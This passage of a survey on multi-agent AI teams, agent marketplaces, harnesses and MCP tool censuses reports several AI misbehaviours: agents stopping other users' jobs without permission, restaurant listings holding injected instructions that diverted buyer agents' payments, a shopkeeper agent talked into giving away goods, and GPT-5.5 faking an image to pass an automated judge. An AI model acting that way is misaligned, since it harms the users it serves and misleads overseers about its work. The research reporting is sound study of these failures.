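When teams in the computing setting grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything also fell, from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, though the users who lost their jobs may have objected.

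The best example of an infrastructure fix comes from the third setting, where personal assistants placed a group order or booking. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always went out before an agent placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read it. Paliskara and colleagues changed the MCP server to block checkout until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed cases with the same models, this raised the share of requests honored from 45.5% to 73.1% for Opus 5 teams and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5 teams.

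Other fixes relied on instructions or a leader. Clearer booking rules raised Opus 5's success in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% it reached with a coordinator. A team lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in computing teams of four and eight, but not in teams of sixteen. But agents that meet on an open network may have no common leader or rules, and each owner might prefer a leader that ranks their own jobs first.

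### Teams of hundreds of agents

The largest teams in these experiments had 52 agents. Laboratories have run far larger ones. In September 2026, Anthropic used about 950 agents to search DNA databases. Paliskara and colleagues also mention OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which came from a large number of agents working together.

These demonstrations show what such teams can achieve, but they don't measure how much the connections between agents contributed. A database search divides easily because each agent can search a different part of the data without communicating with the others. If 950 agents finished in a day, one agent working at the same speed would need about 2.6 years. The time saved may make a project possible, but it comes from running more copies of a model. At a fixed cost per agent, it doesn't raise aggregate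 competence the way better coordination would.

A mathematical proof is a more interesting case because its parts have to fit together and one agent's idea may redirect the others' work. To measure the value of communication, a laboratory could compare a team whose agents exchange messages with a single agent working for longer and with an equally large group whose members never communicate, giving each the same total budget. If the group that never communicated did as well as the team that did, the messages would have added nothing.

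Few people outside the laboratories could afford to run that comparison. Paliskara and colleagues report using about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of their scenarios once, with teams of at most a few dozen Opus 5 agents.

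## Experiments in markets run by agents

In the team experiments, researchers decided in advance which agents would work together. An agent in a market has to find its own partners, agree on a price and judge what it gets. If Hayek's argument carries over to software, such a market should let agents combine skills and knowledge that no single agent has. Since 2025, researchers have built markets of AI agents, some with real goods for sale, to see how well these markets work.

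### A simulated market of 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft Research. In its larger version, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses. The researchers invented the customers and the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in some tests and contractors in others.

One customer wanted crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Search results gave only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent had to message restaurants to learn their prices and amenities. The restaurants' agents replied with offers, and the customer's agent chose one and paid.

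A meal counted as worth twice its average price if the restaurant met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who paid $10 for them gained $12 if the restaurant met every requirement, but lost $10 if it lacked the required live music.

When agents received the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to run their own keyword searches. The commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, so asking about amenities was worthwhile.

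Longer lists of search results reduced the total gain in this experiment, although Shahidi and colleagues expected agents to benefit from comparing thousands of options. Going from 3 results to 100 cut the gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, which Microsoft reports as a fall from 1,800 to 600 units. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they saw. A registry that lists more sellers can therefore leave buyers worse off unless it also ranks those sellers well.

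Agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. Accepting the first of several equally good offers leaves the buyer no worse off. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit explains part of the harm from long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get a poor offer first. A marketplace could reduce this problem without a better model by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together.

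Stronger models were better at resisting manipulation. Some restaurants added fake awards to their descriptions, or text written as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of it, but the instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the restaurants that used them.

### What makes an agent choose a product

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied only how agents choose among products. Their mock online shop showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

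Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all more likely to choose products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column and Claude favored the two middle columns. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time at the bottom right, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. A seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and still sell as much to Claude or GPT-4.1, but with Gemini it could raise its price by only about 17%.

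The position bias persisted when the agents received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, and when they were told in the prompt to ignore position. Standard data feeds for agents therefore won't remove it. But in the restaurant market, the strongest models showed little preference for any position in the search results. They had to request offers before buying, so the order of the replies mattered more than search position.

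A model update can also redirect sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its final release. Sellers can adapt too. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description, that product's market share rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, by as much as 23.6 percentage points.

More capable models choose more consistently, but they differ in what they buy. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels. Five small models nearly always picked the hotel listed first. Among the others, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, from the same options. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 a night for an extra point in a hotel's review score, while the smallest model in the same family would pay about $500. Neither is wrong, because travelers differ too, but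 when a user states no preference, the model's preference decides the booking. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measured how much extra an agent will pay because of a marketing cue, also found a strong bias toward the first option.

### Trading real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Each had a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents bargained in ordinary language, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

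Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people and goods, but only one run's deals were honored. That run and one other used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which agents haggled over the prices of real consumer products, had reached similar conclusions about model size.

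Most of this advantage came at someone else's expense. If Opus sells the bike for $27 more, the buyer pays $27 more, so their combined gain is unchanged. Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but they may have taken some of those deals from Haiku users. The real run produced 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199, so the totals don't suggest that stronger models increased trade.

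People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the goods that Haiku got them. If customers can't recognize a bad agent, competition may do little to improve agents.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees in six offices trade books. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes. A longer interview might supply that information, but a registry or payment system would not. Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected bargaining more than the instructions did.

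Not all markets have been this friendly. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Roberts's *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (2026) reports that when Visa tested agents in November 2026 on tasks such as buying a television, they failed nearly half the time.

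### Hiring agents with other skills

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tested a market in which agents combine skills by hiring one another, which they don't need to do when buying flautas or a used bike. Its 25 agents ran on five models, and each had a package of instructions and scripts for one kind of work, such as coding or data science. They traded 234 benchmark tasks. An agent couldn't do its own tasks, so it invited sealed bids, picked a contractor, inspected the result and chose to pay between half and all of the agreed price.

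Value per completed task, after computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when the agents did their own tasks, and net value per dollar of computing was 1.55 times as high. This is the best evidence here that a market can raise aggregate competence by combining skills. However, Liu and colleagues made the skill packages private. An owner who could copy the coding package would have less reason to hire a coder, so the result applies best to skills, data and permissions that owners can't or won't share.

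Although the agents were already connected, coordinating through bidding, choosing and evaluating took so much computing that contracts for single tasks weren't worthwhile, and agents had to trade in batches of ten. A buyer that deliberated this much over a two-cent query would spend more on computing than on the data. When verifying work, buyers recognized excellent results and obvious failures but were poor at judging those in between, and they underpaid for 14% of adequate work.

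When agents could see which model a partner ran on, trade between model families collapsed, which made the market worse at mixing skills. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. Identity systems help buyers avoid impostors, but they can also give agents a reason to trade only within their own model family.

An agent that wins more work also doesn't necessarily do it better. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a freelance platform where eight models competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. The models' market shares ranged from 3.7% to 15.0%. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B narrowly beat GPT-5, partly by charging less. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

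Chiu and colleagues then changed the platform's rules and kept the agents the same. Publishing the winning prices led agents to undercut one another and spend less time training. Paying agents according to quality instead of a flat fee made them train more and raised the value of the market's output.

### Changing the rules or the model

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, compared models and market rules most directly. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Each of four models played all eight traders under five sets of rules:

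- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a double auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept an existing offer or post their own.
- With posted offers, sellers set prices and buyers take them or leave them.
- With posted bids, buyers set the prices.
- In pair bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random, and each side proposes one price.

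The table gives the share of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
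| Pair bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |
| Average | 72.7% | 81.0% | 56.9% | 68.8% | 69.8% |

The averages differ by up to 32 points between rules and 24 points between models. The rules alone account for about 32% of the variation in the table and the models alone for 22%. The other 46% comes from how well particular models suited particular rules, plus some chance. Gemini, for example, was perfect in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction. Similarly, in the restaurant market, longer search results badly hurt Sonnet 4 but hardly affected GPT-4o.

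GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 allow a small test of changing the model or the market while holding the other fixed. Starting with GPT-5 mini and pair bargaining, switching to GPT-5 adds 2.7 points, switching to a call market adds 37.9, and doing both adds 43.8. The call market also adds more than the larger model from each of the other three starting points. For this pair of models, then, how the agents are connected matters more than which model they use, although the difference in size between the two models may not match a year of progress.

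The call market helps because ordinary code does the hardest part, finding the best trades, and agents only have to name a price. But it needs several buyers and sellers of the same item at the same time, and few agents will want Acme's 2023 revenue figure at once. A seller that uses x402 states a price, which is closer to posted offers, where the models achieved only about two-thirds of the possible gain.

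Agents may also need different rules from people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that double auctions among AI models settled at the competitive price less reliably than auctions among people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where sellers know more than buyers. Agents generally took part more than people had in the same experiment, but trade was much more concentrated. If many buyers' agents choose the same seller, a mistake by that seller affects all of those buyers.

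### Why longer markets could differ

Most of these buyers had made-up preferences that a formula could score. Anthropic's participants had real ones, but they all worked for the company and used its models. The runs were also short. The restaurant agents never learned from earlier purchases, Chupilkin's markets lasted five periods, and Diagon's main runs lasted 24 rounds.

Longer runs would matter most for reputation, which could make verification easier by letting buyers learn from earlier buyers' experience. In Diagon, agents that paid their contractors more fully tended to finish with more money, so reputation may have some effect even within 24 rounds. But a seller on an open network can cheat newcomers before it has a history, or cheat everyone just before it leaves. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tests seller agents in both situations, by letting them sell low-quality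 goods while buyers can't see their record and again in a final round after which the market deletes their reputation. On a real network, a dishonest seller could escape its reputation at any time by closing its account and opening another.

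## Measurements that separate the model from what surrounds it

Benchmarks can help with the first half of the freeze test, in which only the models improve, because a laboratory can give several models the same tasks in the same software. For the second half, researchers have mostly kept a model fixed and changed its harness. The harness is mostly part of the agent, so these comparisons are only a rough guide to what protocols, registries and payment systems add.

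### Different models on the same freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*. The index has 240 projects, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

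In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's web page.

| Model | Score | Projects, if each model attempted all 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |

The best score rose from about 6 projects to 99 in 13 months, but better models don't explain all of the increase. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the index's makers changed the setup in mid-2026. They began running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the companies' own coding harnesses. They also added a tool for operating a screen, gave each project up to 24 hours and access to a powerful graphics chip, and had a second agent criticize the work until it approved the result or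 the budget ran out. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 4.17% in an older harness, and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new one, so the model and the setup improved together.

The gap between models released around the same time is cleaner evidence. The same applications, protocols and online services existed for all of them, so progress in infrastructure can't explain why Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. Chance is also unlikely to explain the 20-point gap, since it would typically shift the difference between two such scores by about four points.

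The harness and the effort could still have differed. Anthropic labels Fable 5.2's score "High effort" and reports the other models at their highest available setting. Fable 5.2 has a score at "Xhigh" elsewhere in the table, so the setting probably didn't favor it. But the table doesn't list each model's harness or budget. If Anthropic followed the index's usual practice, GPT-6 Astra ran in a different harness from the Claude models, which makes comparisons among Claude models safer. Budgets could also have differed. The index's makers had allowed $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices 20% below those of Fable 5.1, so the same budget would buy 25% more tokens, which seems too small an increase to explain the rise from 43 projects to 99.

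METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled pilot experiment. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours.

These results show that a better model can achieve much more with little new infrastructure, but they don't measure how much infrastructure would have added. The freelance agents worked on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, and their projects didn't test whether they could find a seller, buy data or hire a stranger's agent.

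The index also shows why a network of agents might misjudge its own abilities. Its automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice. Agents that relied on such a judge to check one another would report nearly three times as many successes as they had.

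### The same model in different harnesses

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The repeats matter because an agent often passes a task once and fails it the next time. The table shows how many of 45 difficult software repairs each of three models completed, with commas separating repeated runs.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
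|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |

Changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the same run, while changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of easier repairs, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model just a command line.

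Some combinations of model and harness did much better or worse than others. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the difficult repairs, but trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier ones. This seems to be partly because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Of 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. A harness developer could fix this without changing the model, but the fix wouldn't help a model whose responses stay under the limit.

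Harnesses made a larger difference to cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each completed repair cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. A budget of 1,000 yuan would pay for about 234 repairs in Claude Code and 735 in OpenCode. A cheaper harness can triple aggregate competence on such tasks without improving the agent's ability to do them.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran each of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. Scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

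*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) gives a formula for dividing up such results. The score of model m in harness h on run r is

y = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,r)

where μ is the overall average, α is the model's effect, β is the harness's effect, γ is the effect of that particular pairing, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. The harness and the pairing together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer at all than in how good its answers were.

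Applying the formula to the *Harness-Bench* scores gives roughly these shares. Each combination ran only once, so the last column mixes the effect of pairing with chance.

| Models included | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Nine, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Eight, without Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Leaving out two weak models cuts the model's share to about the same size as the harness's, because the eight remaining models have similar scores. Similarly, including one very bad harness would make harnesses look important. These percentages depend on which models and harnesses a study compares, and they don't show whether models or harnesses are improving faster.

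A comparison over time is closer to the freeze test. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its usual score on the 45 difficult repairs. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which a fixed model's score didn't improve significantly while its token use nearly doubled. A year of work on these harnesses added little to what a fixed model could repair. But the freeze test starts with an old model, which might have gained more from the newer harness than a recent model like Opus 5 did.

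METR has repeatedly checked whether its own harnesses make models look weaker than they are. It measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the longest task, in human working time, that the model can reliably complete. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial harnesses with METR's general-purpose ones. Across many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and observing in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, while Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

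The test may have been somewhat unfair to the commercial harnesses, which companies design mainly for people who check in while the agent works. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user. METR's earlier checks, on models from Claude Sonnet 3.7 onward, hadn't found major improvements either.

### Whether better models depend less on the harness

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on software repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied less, from 73.2% to 77.6%. The scores also allow a rough freeze test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% in one harness. Switching to the best other harness added 4.6 points, while switching to Opus 4 added 24.2. Different teams produced these scores, so small differences may reflect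 how each team ran the test.

Yao and colleagues also found that harnesses made less difference to the average scores of stronger models. This pattern was weaker for the share of work that met every requirement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, that share still varied by 9 points between harnesses.

Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, because a harness can add at most 25 points to a model that already scores 75%. The gaps reappear on harder tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4, which consists of command-line tasks with a limit of eight hours each. The model scored 30% in one harness, 49% in Claude Code and 57% in another. The researchers had raised the top-scoring harness's limits on input and output, so some of its lead may come from those settings. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison in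 which stronger models gained less from a better harness on software repair but more on open-ended programming. Each new model may therefore make the harness less important for older tasks while making longer tasks possible, where the harness matters again.

A harness is also more valuable when a model's input is tightly limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) gave models room for only 20,480 tokens of input on 169 software tasks. A harness that managed this space better increased the number of complete solutions for every model, and more than doubled it for Devstral. A model with room for a million tokens would benefit less from such a harness.

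The evidence on tools and teams is just as mixed. Tools widened the better model's lead by 9.9 points in the Qwen3-VL experiment, whereas teams helped some weaker models more than a stronger one in the web research tests. Harness results therefore can't show whether infrastructure in general makes a better model more valuable or partly substitutes for one.

### Converting a tool into training compute

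An investor or forecaster might still want to compare a new tool with a bigger model in a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes one, called compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

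1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance again with the new tool or technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the tool would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no tools, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer. Because GPT-3 still scored lower, the gain from tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

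The figure applies only to those tests. A calculator improves a model at arithmetic, not at the many other things that more training compute usually improves. Current models are also much better at arithmetic without help, so the same tools would probably help them less. Gains can also grow with the model, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a better training method as a function of compute instead of a single number. A method that gives a 2x gain in a small training run might give a 10x gain in a large one.

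Newer estimates mostly measure changes to the model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much training to match o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, on three tests of science and mathematics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" threefold yearly gain from all improvements made after initial training, which would raise its estimate of yearly growth from 25-fold to 75-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that threefold gain is about a quarter of the total. But it includes gains from prompting and extra training as well as tools, so the part due to shared infrastructure must be smaller.

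### Why the two sides are hard to separate

Developers train models to use particular tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Such a model would look weaker in a neutral harness than in its own, and neither score would measure the model alone.

Training a model for its company's own harness doesn't always help. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and in an independent one. The model scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness on tasks in existing software projects, but 23.7 points higher on programming-contest problems. The average scores showed no clear difference, so which harness looked better would have depended on the tasks chosen.

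Training can also give models abilities that harnesses used to provide. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues listed step-by-step prompting as an improvement to a model's surroundings, with a compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many tests. Developers later trained models to reason this way without being asked, and Epoch AI counted the same kind of gain as progress in training.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested how well models could be trained to do alone what other models did with a harness. Models of the same size as those using the harness fell short. Larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. A harness can therefore let a model do things before the next model can do them unaided. In a freeze test, that early benefit would count as a gain from infrastructure one year and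 disappear the next.

Benchmarks also remove connections on purpose. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with web access downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the internet. That was right for a test of programming skill, but a working programmer who finds an existing fix has done the job. A test that treats this as cheating will miss much of a network's usefulness.

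### The missing measurement

A full freeze test would run a population of agents on models from 2024 and from 2026, each with the infrastructure of both years, and give all four combinations the same total budget. The agents would need different owners, data and permissions. Their tasks would need to include some that require a purchase or an unfamiliar specialist and some that require no connection. People would check the results, and repeated runs would show how much the totals vary by chance.

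Recreating the infrastructure of 2024 would be difficult because many of its services have changed or closed. An easier test could use today's services. One group of agents would have registries, shared protocols and small payments, while another would have only web search, ordinary documentation and a payment card. Each group would run once with an older model and once with a newer one. If the newer model completed nearly as many tasks without the registries, protocols and small payments, those systems would mostly be saving it time and money. If it completed far fewer, the researchers could remove one system at a time to find which one it couldn't work without.

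## Field data: what is connected, what is used and what gets in the way

Developers leave a public record when they publish a tool, install one or put an Agent Card on a website. These records show how much infrastructure exists outside the laboratory and, more roughly, how much of it agents use. They can't replace the experiment just described, because models and infrastructure both improved while the records accumulated.

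### Two counts of MCP tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a census from the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 MCP tools on 19,388 servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from the registry Smithery, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, used a language model to reject entries that weren't MCP servers, and kept only servers whose documentation clearly described their tools.

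To test whether grouping tools helps agents choose, Tang and colleagues drew on a much larger census of servers. They collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces, but these pointed to only 124,267 distinct code repositories, so each server appeared about three times on average. One Chinese marketplace had 134,905 valid listings, more than the number of distinct servers across all 17. They then searched the source code with programs that recognize tool declarations in seven programming languages.

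| | Stein | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | GitHub and Smithery | 17 marketplaces |
| Where the tools came from | Documentation | Source code |
| Distinct servers | 19,388 | 124,267 |
| Tools | 177,436 | 1,328,233 |
| Share in software development | 67% | 15% |

Tang and colleagues used more sources and could find tools that the documentation didn't mention, so the difference between the totals doesn't mean that the number of tools rose sevenfold in a few months. Stein's monthly figures are a better guide to growth, and they rose from about 4,900 tools in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026.

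Neither census covers tools that companies keep on private networks. Tang and colleagues also left out servers without public source code, which may include many commercial ones.

### Why the software share is 67% in one census and 15% in the other

Stein had a language model match each tool to O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations and their tasks, which Stein divided into 12 broad kinds of work. One of these covers designing, implementing and maintaining all IT systems, including search and security tools. Tang and colleagues merged the marketplaces' own categories into 18 domains, with separate domains for software development, infrastructure, data, security, artificial intelligence and the web. A tool that queries a database would probably count as IT work for Stein and as data for Tang and colleagues.

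Counting infrastructure as software development raises that category's share in the larger census from 15% to 26%, and counting the other technical domains would raise it further. Much of the gap between the censuses comes from how each defines software development, although Tang and colleagues conclude that MCP has spread beyond the field. Stein's sample may also overrepresent programming, because most people who star GitHub repositories are programmers.

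Installations are even more concentrated. Servers that mainly hold software and IT tools received 90% of the downloads Stein could track, and servers for business, finance and customer service received 5%. Agents can often do software work without MCP, as the comparison with the command line showed. Much of the visible use is therefore in the field where a shared protocol probably adds least to what an agent can do.

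### How many different things the tools do

Tang and colleagues grouped tools that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource into "capabilities". They sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 capabilities, an average of about 16 tools per capability. For example, 18 tools from different servers send an email through Gmail. Counting tools therefore overstates the variety of things agents can do by a factor of about 16.

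Tools are spread very unevenly across capabilities. About 14,600 capabilities, or 24.8%, depend on a single tool. The other 44,300 share nearly 940,000 tools, an average of about 21 each, and a crowded capability can have hundreds. As a result, 98.5% of the classified tools have at least one alternative.

These figures depend on how accurately the tools were grouped. In a sample of 200 tools, 87% were in the right group, and 85% of pairs from the same group could do the same job. Some tools that appear to have an alternative therefore don't. The number of capabilities could also be too high, because the grouping can separate tools by the service they use. An agent that can send email through two services might count as having two capabilities, though most users would call it one.

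Many of the capabilities also existed before MCP. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers by Mastouri and colleagues. The analysis found that 89% of the servers relied at least partly on an existing programming interface, and that 92% of their tools only passed requests on to it. The servers typically exposed only 19% of the operations that the interface offered. A programmer could already have connected an application to these services, so the servers mostly made connecting easier. That supports the additive reading of the claim about infrastructure, but the number of tools overstates the number of new abilities.

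Duplicates are useful because an agent can try another tool when one breaks. If two tools each failed 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail at the same time only 1% of the time. But all 18 Gmail tools would stop working if Gmail did. They also vary in upkeep, with the most recent update anywhere from 15 to 480 days before the census. In 60% of the groups with enough information to compare, some projects were recently active and others weren't. A longer list therefore also gives an agent more tools to check.

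Capabilities that only one tool provides, such as managing a pronunciation dictionary or producing cryptographic proofs, seem mostly to serve small groups of users. The repositories behind them are somewhat more likely than others to be recently active, but they have a median of two GitHub stars. If one of these tools disappeared, its few users couldn't easily replace it, but most agents would be unaffected.

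### From a listing to a completed task

Stein matched 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records from the two main public stores for JavaScript and Python packages. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, much faster than the number of tools.

Download counts measure installations, not tool calls. A coding agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may install the same server every day and never use it, while someone who adds a ready-made connector to a chat application may use it constantly without producing a download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies use routinely.

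In the best-known result, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. Action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending a message. Other tools read information or help the model reason. A web summary of the census, the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, puts the starting share at 24%, which barely changes the trend.

"Use" here again means downloads, and Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 20 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, one installation adds 20 uses to the action total and five to the reading total, even if the agent only reads a page. A few popular servers with many action tools could therefore account for much of the shift. Downloads are concentrated enough for this to happen, since servers published by registered companies hold 5%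 of the tools but received 58% of the downloads.

Stein attributes the rise mainly to tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent with a browser can use many websites that have no MCP server, if its model is good enough to navigate them. The browser tool is shared infrastructure, but under the freeze test, skill at using an unfamiliar site would count as model progress. The trend therefore suggests that better models are replacing some specialized connectors, although many of the downloads could come from developers testing their own websites.

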